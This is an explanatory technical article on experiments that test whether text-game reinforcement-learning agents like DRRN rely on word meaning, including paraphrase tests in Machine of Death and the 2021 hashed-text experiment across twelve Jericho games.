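# Hashed-Text and Perturbation Tests of Whether Text-Game Agents Use Word Meaning

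## Text games, the DRRN agent and what relying on word meaning could mean

A text game, also known as interactive fiction or a text adventure, is a computer game that describes its world in words and is played by typing or choosing text commands. The genre became popular in the early 1980s with Zork, a treasure hunt through an abandoned underground empire. Zork began on a mainframe computer in 1977, and the company Infocom later sold it in three parts. Since about 2015, AI researchers have used text games to train and test agents, which are programs that choose the commands themselves, usually after learning from the points they earn. Apart from the score, the agent and the game exchange only text, so a good score looks like a sign that the agent understands what it reads.

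Several groups have tested that inference by changing the words while leaving the game itself unchanged. They replaced whole passages with arbitrary codes, reworded descriptions or put in invented nouns, and then compared the scores. In the best-known result, from 2021, the agent DRRN scored about as well on codes as on English. How to interpret that result depends on what the agent receives from the game, how it learns, and what counts as a program using a word's meaning.

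### A text game as a decision problem

One scene from Zork I appears repeatedly in this literature. The player is in the living room of a white house. The text mentions a doorway to the east, a wooden door to the west that appears to be nailed shut, a trophy case and a large oriental rug in the middle of the floor. If the player types "move rug", the game replies that the rug now lies to one side and that there was a closed trap door under it. Opening the trap door reveals a staircase down into the dark. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) includes a playthrough in which moving the rug and opening the trap door earn no points, while walking down the staircase earns 25.

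Every text game runs the same loop. The game prints an observation *o*, the text for one step. The player answers with an action *a*, here a short command. The game then updates its internal state, adds a reward *r* (usually zero) to the score and prints the next observation *o′*.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. It treats the loop between agent and game as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the world has a state that the agent never sees directly. One rule, *T*, determines which state follows each action, and another, *R*, determines the reward. The agent knows neither rule. It tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay, so that later rewards count for less.

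Text games are "partially observable", meaning that the current text may not tell the player everything needed to choose an action. In an example from *TextWorld* (Côté, Kádár and colleagues, 2018), a player who finds a locked blue chest needs to know whether a blue key turned up earlier. *Revisiting the Roles of "Text" in Text Games* (Gu, Yao and colleagues, 2022) points out that the living room in Zork I can look identical before and after the player has dealt with the dark place below, although whether to go down depends on which of the two it is.

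### Jericho and the valid-action list

Most of the experiments with DRRN use Jericho, a software environment that Hausknecht and colleagues released in 2019. It connects a learning program to games written for human players, including Zork I. The program sends a command and gets back the text, the reward and a flag that marks the end of the game. Researchers still use Jericho, and *PriorZero* (2026) reports results on four of its games, including Zork I.

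Zork I is a parser game, which means the player can type anything but the program recognizes only a little of it. Its vocabulary of 697 words allows more than 200 billion four-word commands, nearly all of them useless. *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "eat troll with egg", produced by drawing words at random. Jericho reduces the number of possible commands by supplying the game's own command templates, which are patterns with up to two blanks. Filling Zork I's 237 templates with the 697 words still gives about 115 million commands.

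For agents that cannot handle 115 million options, Jericho can also compute a valid-action list of the commands that have an effect in the current state. It saves the game, identifies the objects at hand and fills each template with every combination of them. It then runs each resulting command, adds it to the list if the game's internal record of objects and places has changed, and restores the saved game before trying the next. It occasionally misses a command that works, because some changes appear only in variables outside that record. At the opening of Zork I, according to Microsoft's *Jericho Quick-start*, the list has four entries: south, open mailbox, west and north.

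The papers call this the valid-action handicap, and the name is fair, since no human player gets such a list. The list can even reveal things the text has not. A Microsoft Research blog post about the 2021 experiment shows a list that includes "take off watch" when the text has not mentioned a watch. The list also makes it easier for an agent to rely on memory, because it usually holds 10 to 100 commands.

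Researchers who work with Jericho usually have their software issue "inventory" and "look" after each real command, save the two answers and then restore the game so that the extra commands don't use up moves. The observation then has three parts. After "open window" behind the white house, for example, the agent gets the game's reply (the window is now open wide enough to get in), the list of what the player carries (a leaflet) and the description of the place, which now includes an open window. The combined text changes whenever something in the room or in the player's hands changes, so two different situations share the same text less often than they would if the agent saw only the reply, which may be a single word like "Taken."

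### How DRRN works

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, He, Chen and colleagues (2015) designed the Deep Reinforcement Relevance Network (DRRN) for games that offer a few written options at each step. Networks for video games normally have one output per action, which works for a joystick's fixed set of positions but not for written options, which have no fixed set. DRRN instead takes the text of the situation and the text of an action as input, and computes one number for each pairing. The valid-action list turns Zork I into a multiple-choice game of this sort, which is how DRRN came to play it.

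The 2015 version looked only at which words occurred in a text and ignored their order. Later work replaced this with gated recurrent units, or GRUs. A GRU is a small neural network that takes in a text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one) and updates a vector of numbers after each. The formula, in the form that Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021), in *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, give it, is short:

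Q(o, a) = g(f_o(o), f_a(a))

Here *o* is the observation and *a* is one command from the valid-action list. Two separate encoders, f_o and f_a, turn the observation and the command into vectors. A small feed-forward network, *g*, takes the two vectors joined end to end and returns a single number, the Q-value, which is the total future reward, discounted by γ, that the agent expects from taking *a* after *o*. Gu and colleagues build f_o from three GRUs, one each for the reply, the inventory and the place description.

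Learning consists of making these numbers agree with what happens in play. The agent stores its experiences in a memory, each with an observation, an action, the reward and the next observation. It then draws batches from the memory and adjusts its weights to shrink the temporal-difference loss:

L = (r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a))²

The maximum is taken over all commands *a′* on the valid-action list for the next observation *o′*. The value of a command should equal its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next command. When the two sides differ, training adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the gap.

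Hausknecht and colleagues print a playthrough with DRRN's Q-values at every step, which supplies real numbers for a worked example. The agent has opened the trap door and picked up the lantern and the sword. Its value for "down" is 31.94. It goes down, collects 25 points and finds itself in the dark, where its best option is "turn on lantern", with a value of 7.35. With γ = 0.9, the target is 25 + 0.9 × 7.35 = 31.615. The old estimate was 0.325 above the target, so the loss is 0.325², or about 0.106. In the simplest form of the method, also given by He and colleagues, the program keeps a table of Q-values and moves the entry by a learning rate times the error. A learning rate of 0.1 would lower the value of "down" from 31.94 to about 31.91.

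The same calculation for the three commands before it gives this:

| Command | Q-value | Reward | Best Q-value next | Target with γ = 0.9 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| push rug | 23.47 | 0 | 26.00 | 23.40 | −0.07 |
| open cover | 26.00 | 0 | 28.88 | 25.99 | −0.01 |
| take all | 28.88 | 0 | 31.94 | 28.75 | −0.13 |
| down | 31.94 | 25 | 7.35 | 31.62 | −0.32 |

The errors are small because this agent had finished training, and they also suggest that 0.9 is close to the discount it trained with. Errors are much larger early in training. Suppose all values are near zero when the agent first happens to go down the stairs. The target for "down" is then about 25, and so is the error. Once "down" has a value of 25, the target for "take all" becomes 22.5, then the one for "open cover" becomes 20.25, and then the one for "push rug" becomes about 18.2. Value spreads backwards in this way, one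 command at a time, until the agent favors pushing the rug even though that has never earned it any points.

Each update to a table changes only one entry, but each update to DRRN changes the weights of its two encoders, which process every text in the game. An update for one observation therefore also shifts the values of other observations, especially those with similar wording.

The last piece is the choice of a command. During play DRRN does not always take the one with the highest value, since it would then never find out about the others. It draws at random, with probabilities from the softmax formula:

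π(a | o) = exp(Q(o, a)) / Σ exp(Q(o, a′))

The denominator sums over the whole valid-action list, which has nine commands in the living room. "Push rug" has a value of 23.47 and "take all" has 23.46, so their probabilities are about 43 and 42 percent. "Open trophy", at 21.44, gets less than 6 percent, and the agent almost never picks "throw leaflet at lantern", which has a value of 14.58.

DRRN's scores are still low. Hausknecht and colleagues trained a separate set of agents on each game and tested them on that same game. Across their games, DRRN averaged 10.7 percent of the maximum score, against 1.8 percent for an agent that picked at random from eleven common commands. On Zork I it averaged 32.6 points out of 350. The scores in the DRRN experiments thus mostly reflect play in the opening stretch of a game. More recent work tests language models that write their own commands. *TextQuests*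 (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025), for example, covers 25 Infocom games.

### Three ways to use a word

In Zork I, the trap door has crashed shut behind the player. The game text describes the place as pitch black and warns that a creature called a grue is likely to eat the player. The agent in the printed playthrough has 19 commands to choose from. It gives the highest value to "turn on lantern" and a negative value to every command that would take it further into the dark. The words affected what it did, but they could have done so in at least three ways.

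The words may work as a label. The passage about the dark differs from every other passage in the game, and the agent has been there many times. It has, in effect, stored that the command turns out well after this text. Any other unique mark, such as a room number or a string of random digits, would do the same job.

They may also work through similarities that the agent has learned inside the game. The valid-action list in the living room sometimes includes "turn on lantern" and sometimes "turn on brass", two names for the same action, and an encoder can learn to give them similar vectors because they lead to similar results. Observations that share most of their wording also tend to get similar vectors, so experience with one carries over to the other. The word "grue" can acquire a meaning of this kind too, from what tends to happen after it appears. The carry-over can also mislead the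 agent. Gu and colleagues describe two observations that differ only in whether the inventory includes a lantern. A GRU might encode them almost identically, even though the player can explore underground with the lantern and dies without it.

Finally, the words may connect to knowledge from outside the game. A person who has never played Zork knows that a lamp gives light and will pick up the lantern without having to die in the cellar first. They will also try moving a rug before knocking on a door that is nailed shut, an example from *Keep CALM and Explore*, and will expect jumping off a cliff to end badly. In the POMDP terms used by Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht, the texts can identify observations and actions, but they can also give clues about *T* and *R*, the hidden rules that determine what happens next and how much reward it earns. DRRN has no obvious way to get such clues from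 outside the game, because it learns its encoders from the reward of the game it is playing. An agent that uses a pretrained language model as its encoder can get them from pretraining.

Most people would say that an agent using outside knowledge of words grasps their meaning, but few would say so of an agent that uses words only as labels. Using resemblances learned in play is an intermediate case. The experiments are meant to measure how much of an agent's score would remain if its words were only labels, and how much depends on resemblances between texts or on knowledge the agent brought with it. The score on the original game cannot be used to separate these three uses, since all of them can lead to the same command.

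To separate them, researchers alter the text either before training or after it. In a retraining test, the agent trains and is scored on the altered text, and its score is compared with that of an agent that had the original text throughout. The hashing experiment of Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht has this design. In an after-training test, the agent trains on the original text and sees the altered version only when it is scored, as when He and colleagues gave a trained DRRN reworded actions. Gruppi, Murugesan and colleagues (2024) ran both kinds of test in *On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained one agent on hashed text from the start, and they gave trained agents observations that were paraphrased or had words replaced with synonyms.

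## The 2016 paraphrase test of DRRN

Ji He and colleagues, who designed DRRN, also ran the first after-training test on it. They presented the final version of their paper at a computational linguistics conference in August 2016, and in the abstract they conclude that the model extracts meaning and does more than memorize strings of text. They based that conclusion on a test using a game whose actions two people had reworded.

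Branavan, Silver and Barzilay (2012) had already used altered text as a control in *Learning to Win by Reading Manuals in a Monte-Carlo Framework*. Their agent, which consults the manual of the strategy game Civilization II, won 53.7 percent of its games within 100 steps with the real manual and 40.3 percent with the manual's words shuffled into random positions. Their best version without any text won 26.1 percent, so about half of the gain from the manual remained after shuffling.

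### A bag-of-words agent in Machine of Death

The DRRN in the 2016 experiment was cruder than the GRU version that later played Zork I. Its encoders received each text as a bag of words, which is a list with one entry for every word in the vocabulary, recording how often that word occurs in the text. The first layer of the action encoder then computes

h = f(b + Σ n_w v_w)

Here n_w is the number of times the word *w* occurs, v_w is a vector of weights that the agent has learned for that word, *b* is a constant vector and *f* is a fixed nonlinear function such as tanh. The sum contains no information about word order, and a word outside the vocabulary adds nothing to it. A second layer transforms the result again. The observation encoder works the same way with its own vocabulary, and the Q-value is the inner product of the two final vectors:

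Q(o, a) = h_o · h_a

The agent scores an action by multiplying its vector entry by entry with the vector of the observation it follows, then adding up the products. Training turns the vectors of good actions toward the observation's vector and those of bad actions away from it.

The test used Machine of Death, a game by Hulk Handsome. Emily Short (2013), in *IF Comp 2013*, describes it as a choice-based short story about a world in which people can learn how they will die, but not when. A machine in a shopping mall tests the player's blood and prints a card with a vague cause of death. According to the 2013 review *"Machine of Death" by Hulk Handsome*, the cards range from "old age" to "shot through the heart by Bon Jovi". The game draws one of three cards at random, and each leads into a separate story.

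He and colleagues assigned points to the endings by hand, up to 30, according to whether the character survives, how his friendship turns out and whether he overcomes his fear. Every step before the ending carries a small penalty. The agent has at most nine options at a time. Some are full sentences, and others are clickable words or phrases in the text, such as "poster". The program shuffled the options at every step so that the agent could not learn to choose by position.

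Untrained agents averaged about −8 points. Eight human players averaged −5.5 on their first attempts and 16.0 once they had some experience. The DRRN with 100 entries in each vector reached 11.2.

### The reworded game

For the test, two people wrote 153 paraphrases of the actions and left the observations unchanged. Because an action can appear in more than one situation, these gave 532 observation-action pairs. The machine-made paraphrases that Gruppi and colleagues later used in Zork I did change the observations.

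Of the words in the paraphrases, 18.6 percent were new to the agent, and the BLEU score between the old and new actions was 0.325. BLEU, a metric from machine translation, measures what share of the one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences in a text also occur in a reference text. It takes the geometric mean of the four shares and lowers the score if the text is shorter than the reference. Identical texts score 1, so a score of 0.325 means that the two people changed most of the longer phrases.

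He et al. measured the effect in two ways. The simpler measure is the average reward over many games, where each game's reward is the points for its ending minus the step penalties. They compared DRRN with other networks, including PA-DQN, which takes the observation and one action as a single input and returns one number.

| Agent | Original actions | Reworded actions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
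| DRRN, 100 entries | 11.2 | 10.5 | −0.7 |
| DRRN, 50 entries | 10.7 | 8.3 | −2.4 |
| DRRN, 20 entries | 9.2 | 7.3 | −1.9 |
| PA-DQN | 3.4 | 3.6 | +0.2 |

The largest DRRN lost 0.7 points, about as much as the standard deviation between its training runs on the original game. The smaller versions lost more but still beat PA-DQN easily.

The other measure compares Q-values directly. For each of the 532 pairs, the trained agent has an old value *q*, for the original wording, and a new value *q′*, for the paraphrase. He and colleagues report a "predictive R-squared" of 0.95 between the two. They don't define the term, but the usual formula is

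R² = 1 − Σ(q′ − q)² / Σ(q − q̄)²

where q̄ is the average of the old values. The numerator adds up the squared changes caused by the rewording, and the denominator shows how much the old values varied to begin with. If the rewording changes nothing, R² is 1. On this reading, 0.95 means that the squared changes came to 5 percent of the original variation.

### Q-values in one scene

The paper lists Q-values for a scene in which the player is walking along a street when the people nearby look up in terror and flee. The game offers two options, looking up or walking on. Ji He and colleagues added the paraphrases of both, along with six actions they made up using words the agent knew. They classed these six as helpful, harmful or irrelevant to the scene.

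| Kind of action | Wording | Q-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Look up | 16.6 |
| Original | Ignore the alarm of others and continue moving forward | −21.5 |
| Reworded | Turn up and look | 17.5 |
| Reworded | Disregard the caution of others and keep pushing ahead | −11.9 |
| Invented, positive | Stay there | 2.8 |
| Invented, positive | Stay calmly | 2.0 |
| Invented, negative | Screw it. I'm going carefully | −17.4 |
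| Invented, negative | Yell at everyone | −13.5 |
| Invented, irrelevant | Insert a coin | −1.4 |
| Invented, irrelevant | Throw a coin to the ground | −3.6 |

The agent still prefers to look up after the rewording. It chooses by softmax, so a gap of 29 points leaves practically no chance of picking the other option. "Turn up and look" contains both words of the original, and its value moved by only 0.9. But the paraphrase of the other option keeps only four of the original nine words ("the", "of", "others" and "and"), and its value rose by 9.6 points, which removes nearly half of the original penalty. For these two pairs alone, R² is about 0.87.

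The invented actions are better evidence for DRRN. "Yell at everyone" shares no words with either original option but still gets a strongly negative value, while the two actions with coins stay close to zero. Elsewhere in the game, after a passage about a dull but well-paid job, a real option that starts with "Screw it. I'm going to find a new life right now" has a value of 23.2. In the street scene, an invented action with nearly the same opening has a value of −17.4. A fixed score for each word would not produce this difference, so the agent has learned how words combine with situations. That fits the use of resemblances learned in play. However, the experimenters wrote and labeled these six examples themselves, for a single scene.

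### How shared words could carry the agent through

Passing the paraphrase test requires less than the abstract suggests, because a bag-of-words agent can pass without having learned that a phrase and its paraphrase mean the same thing. "Look up" enters the network as v_look + v_up, and "turn up and look" enters it as v_look + v_up + v_turn + v_and. The paraphrase adds two terms to the same sum, and the agent will behave as before if those terms are small or point in a direction that doesn't change its behavior.

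BLEU understates this overlap. "Turn up and look" shares no two-word sequence with "Look up", so BLEU scores it as a drastic change, although a program that ignores word order still finds both original words. Single words nearly always match more often than longer sequences do, so the overlap available to DRRN was probably well above 0.325. The two people also left some single-word actions unchanged because every synonym was outside the agent's vocabulary. Replacing those actions would have required the agent to know a synonym it had never seen, and DRRN starts the game without such knowledge.

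The unchanged observations also help the agent, because they identify exactly where it is in the story and leave it only a few options to choose from. A program could store each observation as a bare code number, together with the original options and their values. Given a paraphrased option, it would find the stored option that shares the most words with it and use that option's value. In the street scene, this program matches both paraphrases correctly and chooses to look up, without any knowledge of what the words mean. The test did rule out memorization of each action as one indivisible string, since a program that relied on it would have no entry for the new wording and would fail.

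R² is weaker evidence than the reward. An agent that ignored the actions and gave every option after an observation the same value would play at random, but its R² would be exactly 1 because rewording the actions would change none of its values. The results for the other networks suggest that this is a real problem. PA-DQN had an R² of 0.97, higher than DRRN's, and was the weakest player of the four networks for which He and colleagues report R². A DRRN with a small neural network in place of the inner product had 0.90. The fourth network, MA-DQN, which takes all the options as input at once, had 0.84.

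R² can also be high when errors are large enough to change close decisions. In another scene the player is drinking tea with a stranger, and the trained DRRN values asking about blood stains at 7.5, waiting at 6.6 and drinking the tea at 5.5. The softmax formula gives these options probabilities of about 64, 25 and 9 percent. If the old values across the game had a standard deviation of 12 points, an R² of 0.95 would allow a typical error of about 2.7 points, enough to reverse the order of all three. Such reversals affect the average reward, so the comparison of 10.5 with 11.2 is more informative than R².

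Some of DRRN's success may still come from similarities it learned during play. If "keep" and "continue" led to similar outcomes in the game, training could have given them similar vectors. Sorting the paraphrases by how many words they share with the originals would help separate the effect of these learned similarities from that of shared words, but He and colleagues report only pooled figures.

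### A repeat with an agent that reads word order

In a master's thesis, *Using reinforcement learning to learn how to play text-based games*, Zelinka (2018) tested a related agent on the same reworded game. The agent reads words in order through an LSTM, a recurrent network similar to a GRU, and uses the same word vectors for observations and actions. Zelinka objected that a bag of words can't distinguish a treasure chest on the left and a dragon on the right from the opposite arrangement. The new agent played better, averaging about 15.4 points on the original Machine of Death, where Zelinka puts the best possible average at about 21.4. It played two of the three stories perfectly and was erratic in the third.

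Zelinka's agent, however, was unreliable on the reworded game. Zelinka trained several copies that did almost equally well on the original wording, but some did better on the paraphrases than DRRN had and others did much worse. Zelinka also tested the agent on the reworded actions repeatedly while it was training on the originals, to average out lucky results. By this measure, the agent had some success in only one of the three stories.

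One likely reason is that the outcome of these games depends on few decisions. A single wrong choice can lead straight to a bad ending, so a slight shift in Q-values may lose the agent most of its points. Luck can also help an agent, and one that picked at random finished with a positive score in 8.12 percent of 10,000 games. Reading word order may also have made Zelinka's agent more fragile, since "Turn up and look" is a new sequence for an LSTM even though it contains both words of "Look up". The experiment can't confirm this, because the agent differs from DRRN in several other ways, including how it compares the two vectors and always taking the highest-valued option during tests. The experiment does show that agents with equal scores on the original text can differ greatly in how they handle new wording.

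Zelinka also set a much harder test, in which the agent trained on five games and then played a sixth that it had never seen. *Baselines for Reinforcement Learning in Text Games* (2018), a later paper by Zelinka, gives the average rewards:

| Game | Words also found in the other games | Random play | After training on the other five | After training on this game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Red Hair | 92.3% | −11.4 | −10.0 | 19.3 |
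| Cat Simulator 2016 | 79.4% | −0.6 | 5.7 | 19.4 |
| Transit | 72.7% | −10.1 | −10.2 | 19.5 |
| Saving John | 68.4% | −8.6 | −11.2 | 19.4 |
| Machine of Death | 56.0% | −10.8 | −15.1 | 15.4 |
| Star Court | 33.7% | −11.6 | −13.2 | −2.2 |

The agent beat random play only in the two games with the most familiar vocabulary, and it still scored far below what it could reach with training. It had already seen more than 90% of the words in The Red Hair, and it gained 1.4 points from them. Zelinka warns against reading too much into the failure, since the games have different aims and a good choice in one can be a bad choice in another. Even a reader who understood every word could lose points for that reason. The paraphrase test avoids this problem by keeping the story and endings the same, but this also lets the agent use everything it has memorized about them.

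## The 2021 hashing experiment on twelve text games

In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao and colleagues replaced every observation and command with an arbitrary code. This removed all the familiar words, many of which a paraphrase would leave in place. They trained a DRRN on the codes from scratch and compared its scores with those of a DRRN trained on the English text. Over twelve games, the agent trained on codes averaged 25 percent of the possible points, compared with 21 percent for the agent trained on English.

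Yao did part of the work as an intern at Microsoft. Yao and colleagues presented a short version at a workshop in 2020, then published the final paper in June 2021 with the same scores and some further tests.

DRRN starts with no knowledge of English, so hashing can only remove the similarities between texts that it learns during play. If those similarities added many points to its score, the agent given hashed text should have scored much lower than the one given the original text.

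### From a text to a fixed random vector

The hashed version of DRRN, called HASH, has no GRUs. It computes the vector for a text in four steps:

1. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The program borrows from the earlier code of Hausknecht and colleagues, whose vocabulary has 8,000 entries and comes from records of people playing interactive fiction. "Open trap" might become the pair (412, 2087).
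2. Python's built-in hash function turns the whole sequence of numbers into a single integer. The same sequence always gives the same integer, and a sequence that differs in one place gives an unrelated one.
3. That integer becomes the seed of a random number generator. A seed is a starting point, and a generator that starts from the same seed always produces the same numbers.
4. The generator draws *d* numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and these numbers are the vector.

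If *h* stands for the first two steps and G for the last two, the encoder and the Q-value are

f̂(x) = G(h(x))

Q(o, a) = g(f̂(o), f̂(a))

The encoder f̂ stays fixed throughout training. Only *g*, the small network that turns the two vectors into a Q-value, learns. In the code Yao and colleagues released, a single option switches the training script from the ordinary DRRN to HASH.

The paper gives the vector's length only as the symbol *d*. *Language Model-In-The-Loop* (2023), which trained DRRN on Jericho games for the same number of steps, used vectors of 128 numbers. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. For random vectors of 128 numbers, it averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√128, or about 0.09, so two such vectors are nearly always close to perpendicular. The vector for "open trap" is thus no closer to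 the one for "open case" than to the one for "north".

Identical strings get identical codes, so "north" has the same code in every room, and the agent gets the same codes again whenever it returns to a situation with exactly the same text. The codes preserve nothing else about the wording. "Turn on lantern" and "turn on brass" have the same effect in Zork I, but HASH has to learn the value of each separately. If an observation gains one word, its new code is unrelated to the old one.

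According to Gu and colleagues, whose team included Yao, HASH makes separate codes for the game's reply, the inventory and the description of the place, and then joins the three vectors, a detail the formula leaves out. When the player enters another room carrying the same things, the inventory code stays the same while the description code changes. The agent therefore receives somewhat more information than a single arbitrary number per situation would provide.

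To see how hashing affects the vectors, Yao and colleagues plotted them for a series of Zork I observations using t-SNE, which places similar vectors close together on a flat map. The living room observations were scattered randomly across the map under HASH, but not with the GRU encoders.

### One step of Zork I in three forms

The experiment includes another agent with reduced text, MIN-OB (short for "minimizing observation"). It keeps the GRUs and the English commands but cuts each observation down to the name of the place. The paper illustrates the conditions with the step in which the player moves the rug:

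| | English | MIN-OB | HASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation 21 | The living room, with its doors, trophy case and large rug; the player carries a brass lantern | Living Room | 0x6fc |
| Action 21 | move rug | move rug | 0x3a04 |
| Observation 22 | The rug moves aside and reveals a closed trap door; the room and inventory follow | Living Room | 0x103b |
| Action 22 | open trap | open trap | 0x16bb |

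The codes are integers in hexadecimal notation, so 0x6fc is 1,788. They are kept short for illustration, since the integers Python produces usually have 18 or 19 digits.

A person could still play the MIN-OB version to some extent. They could guess from "open trap" that there is a trap door, even if no description mentions one. Some commands, such as picking up gold, also look promising in any situation. MIN-OB was meant to isolate what the commands contribute in this way. The HASH version would be nearly unplayable for a person, who would have to find out by trial and error what 0x3a04 does.

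For a program, the important difference may be that MIN-OB gives the agent the same observation before and after the rug moves, while HASH gives it two different observations, though both are meaningless.

### Training and scoring

Hausknecht and colleagues had tested DRRN on 32 games. Yao and colleagues used twelve Jericho games, leaving out those on which DRRN cannot score. This selection is unlikely to favor HASH, because it would exclude any game on which only HASH scored.

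All the agents chose from the valid-action list, and DRRN and HASH received the usual three-part observation. Each agent trained for 100,000 steps on 8 parallel copies of a game and learned from stored experiences, replaying some more often than others. Gu and colleagues, who reused these settings, ended each episode (one play of the game from its opening) after at most 100 commands and counted 1,000 episodes of training.

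Each agent had three independent training runs per game. The final score is the average over the last 100 episodes of training. There is no separate test phase, so the agent still samples its commands from the softmax probabilities during these episodes, and the score includes any points lost to this exploration. The paper also reports each agent's highest single-episode score, averaged over the three runs.

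The main experiment used a fixed random seed for each game. This seed controls the game's chance events, such as when the thief appears in Zork I, and is unrelated to the seeds inside HASH. With a fixed seed, a sequence of commands that worked in one episode will work again in the next.

### The scores

Each cell gives the final score, then the highest score seen during training. The last column is the most points the game allows.

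| Game | DRRN | MIN-OB | HASH | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balances | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 10 / 10 | 51 |
| Deephome | 57 / 66 | 8.5 / 27 | 58 / 67 | 300 |
| Detective | 290 / 337 | 86.3 / 350 | 290 / 317 | 360 |
| Dragon | −5.0 / 6 | −5.4 / 3 | −5.0 / 7 | 25 |
| Enchanter | 20 / 20 | 20 / 40 | 20 / 30 | 400 |
| Inhumane | 21.1 / 45 | 12.4 / 40 | 21.9 / 45 | 90 |
| Library | 15.7 / 21 | 12.8 / 21 | 17 / 21 | 30 |
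| Ludicorp | 12.7 / 23 | 11.6 / 21 | 14.8 / 23 | 150 |
| Omniquest | 4.9 / 5 | 4.9 / 5 | 4.9 / 5 | 50 |
| Pentari | 26.5 / 45 | 21.7 / 45 | 51.9 / 60 | 70 |
| Zork I | 39.4 / 53 | 29 / 46 | 35.5 / 50 | 350 |
| Zork III | 0.4 / 4.5 | 0.0 / 4 | 0.4 / 4 | 7 |
| Average normalized score | .21 / .38 | .12 / .35 | .25 / .39 | |

HASH had a lower final score than DRRN on only one game, Zork I, with 35.5 points against 39.4. The two agents tied on six games, and HASH was ahead on the other five. Its lead on Deephome and Inhumane was a point or less, which is probably why Microsoft Research, in a blog post about the paper, counts only three games where HASH did better.

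Three of the six ties, on Balances, Enchanter and Omniquest, are weak evidence about the value of text. MIN-OB, which reads only the name of the place, also has the same final score on those games as the agent that reads everything, so something other than the wording of the observations limits scores there. The ties on Detective and Zork III, and the near-tie on Deephome, are better evidence, because cutting the observations lowered the score on those games.

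### How much rests on Pentari

HASH, which reads codes instead of English, averaged .25 to DRRN's .21, but 86 percent of the unrounded gap comes from one game, Pentari. HASH scored 51.9 of 70 possible points there and DRRN scored 26.5, for normalized scores of .741 and .379. Spread over the twelve games, that difference of .363 adds .030 to HASH's average, out of a total gap of .035 before rounding.

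The averages can be recalculated from the table with one game left out. The second row below omits Pentari, and the third omits Detective, the game on which MIN-OB loses most.

| Games in the average | DRRN | MIN-OB | HASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | .21 | .12 | .25 |
| Without Pentari | .20 | .10 | .20 |
| Without Detective | .16 | .11 | .20 |

Without Pentari, DRRN averages .196 and HASH .201, a difference of half a percentage point, which gives no reason to think that hashing helps in general. HASH is ahead on five of the six games that are not ties, but this is also weak evidence, because six tosses of a fair coin split at least that unevenly, in either direction, 22 percent of the time. The median difference over the twelve games is zero.

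Processing English text also doesn't seem to explain DRRN's low score on Pentari. Gu and colleagues list much higher scores for two agents that process the English text and are more elaborate than DRRN. MPRC-DQN, which looks up relevant earlier observations, scored 44.4, and KG-A2C, which builds a graph of the objects in the game, scored 48.2. These agents differ from DRRN in many ways, so the comparison is loose. But it suggests that the low score of 26.5 is particular to DRRN, perhaps because some of its three runs got stuck.

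Some later accounts report HASH's apparent advantage. Gu and colleagues write that DRRN does slightly better when hash codes replace its text encoders. They reprint the scores for six of the twelve games, including Pentari, with averages of .28 for DRRN and .34 for HASH. On the other five games, both average .26. The wording in the Microsoft Research post, that HASH achieved "comparable scores", fits the data better.

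### Three runs and the opening stretch of a game

With three runs per game and no error bars, it is hard to say which of the smaller differences are real. On Zork I, for example, HASH trails by 3.9 points. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two three-run averages has a standard error of about 0.82*s*, so 3.9 points would be at least two standard errors only if *s* were no more than 2.4 points.

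The paper doesn't report *s*. The only scores it gives for individual runs are the highest Zork I scores of another variant, trained with an extra loss, which were 54, 94 and 113. Highest scores vary more than averages over 100 episodes, but such a wide spread is still a reason not to read much into 3.9 points. The one game on which English scored higher may therefore be another tie.

More runs would have taken a lot of computing time. Gu and colleagues needed about 40 hours on one graphics card to train their extended version of DRRN for 100,000 steps. Training four agents three times on each of the twelve games required 144 runs.

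The agents also earned only a small share of the possible points in most games. DRRN got more than half only on Detective and Library. It got 11 percent on Zork I, 10 percent on Omniquest, 8 percent on Ludicorp, 6 percent on Zork III and 5 percent on Enchanter, and its score on Dragon was negative. In a Zork I playthrough printed by Gu and colleagues, climbing into the kitchen earns 10 points and the trap door earns 25, for a total of 35 after ten commands. HASH's average score on Zork I was almost exactly the same, and DRRN's was not much higher.

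Agents using the valid-action list can get much further in Zork I than the 2021 agents did. *Multi-Stage Episodic Control for Strategic Exploration in Text Games* (Tuyls, Yao and colleagues, 2022) reports 103 points for an agent that imitates its own best episodes to return to promising places and explores from there. The 2021 agents' similar scores with English and codes on Zork I therefore mostly reflect play in the first few rooms. Later in the game, an agent meets more objects and more commands it has never tried, so resemblance between texts could matter more. We can't tell from the 2021 scores whether it does, because neither agent regularly got that far.

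### What the drop under MIN-OB shows

MIN-OB ties DRRN's final score on three of the twelve games and scores lower on the other nine. Its average is .12, compared with .21 for DRRN. Detective accounts for half of the total gap, but without that game MIN-OB still averages .11 to DRRN's .16.

The highest scores suggest that DRRN needs the descriptions for some reason other than understanding them. On Detective, MIN-OB averaged 350 points in its best episodes, more than the full DRRN's 337. The maximum is 360, so each of the three runs must have reached at least 330 at some point. Yet MIN-OB's final score was only 86.3, because the agent found commands that nearly complete the game but could not repeat them reliably. Over all twelve games, its highest scores average .35, close to DRRN's .38, with Deephome and Dragon as the main exceptions.

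The MIN-OB formula shows where the difficulty comes from:

Q(o, a) = g(f_o(loc(o)), f_a(a))

Here loc(o) is the name of the place. The Q-value of a command depends only on that name and the command, so "down" in the living room has the same value whether or not the player is carrying the lantern needed to survive below. Because the training loss is a squared error, this value settles near the average of the targets. If the agent is in each situation equally often and the targets are 30 and 0, the value settles near 15, which is wrong in both situations. The valid-action list helps a little, since it includes "down" only when the trap door is open, but the agent cannot distinguish two situations in the same place with the same valid commands.

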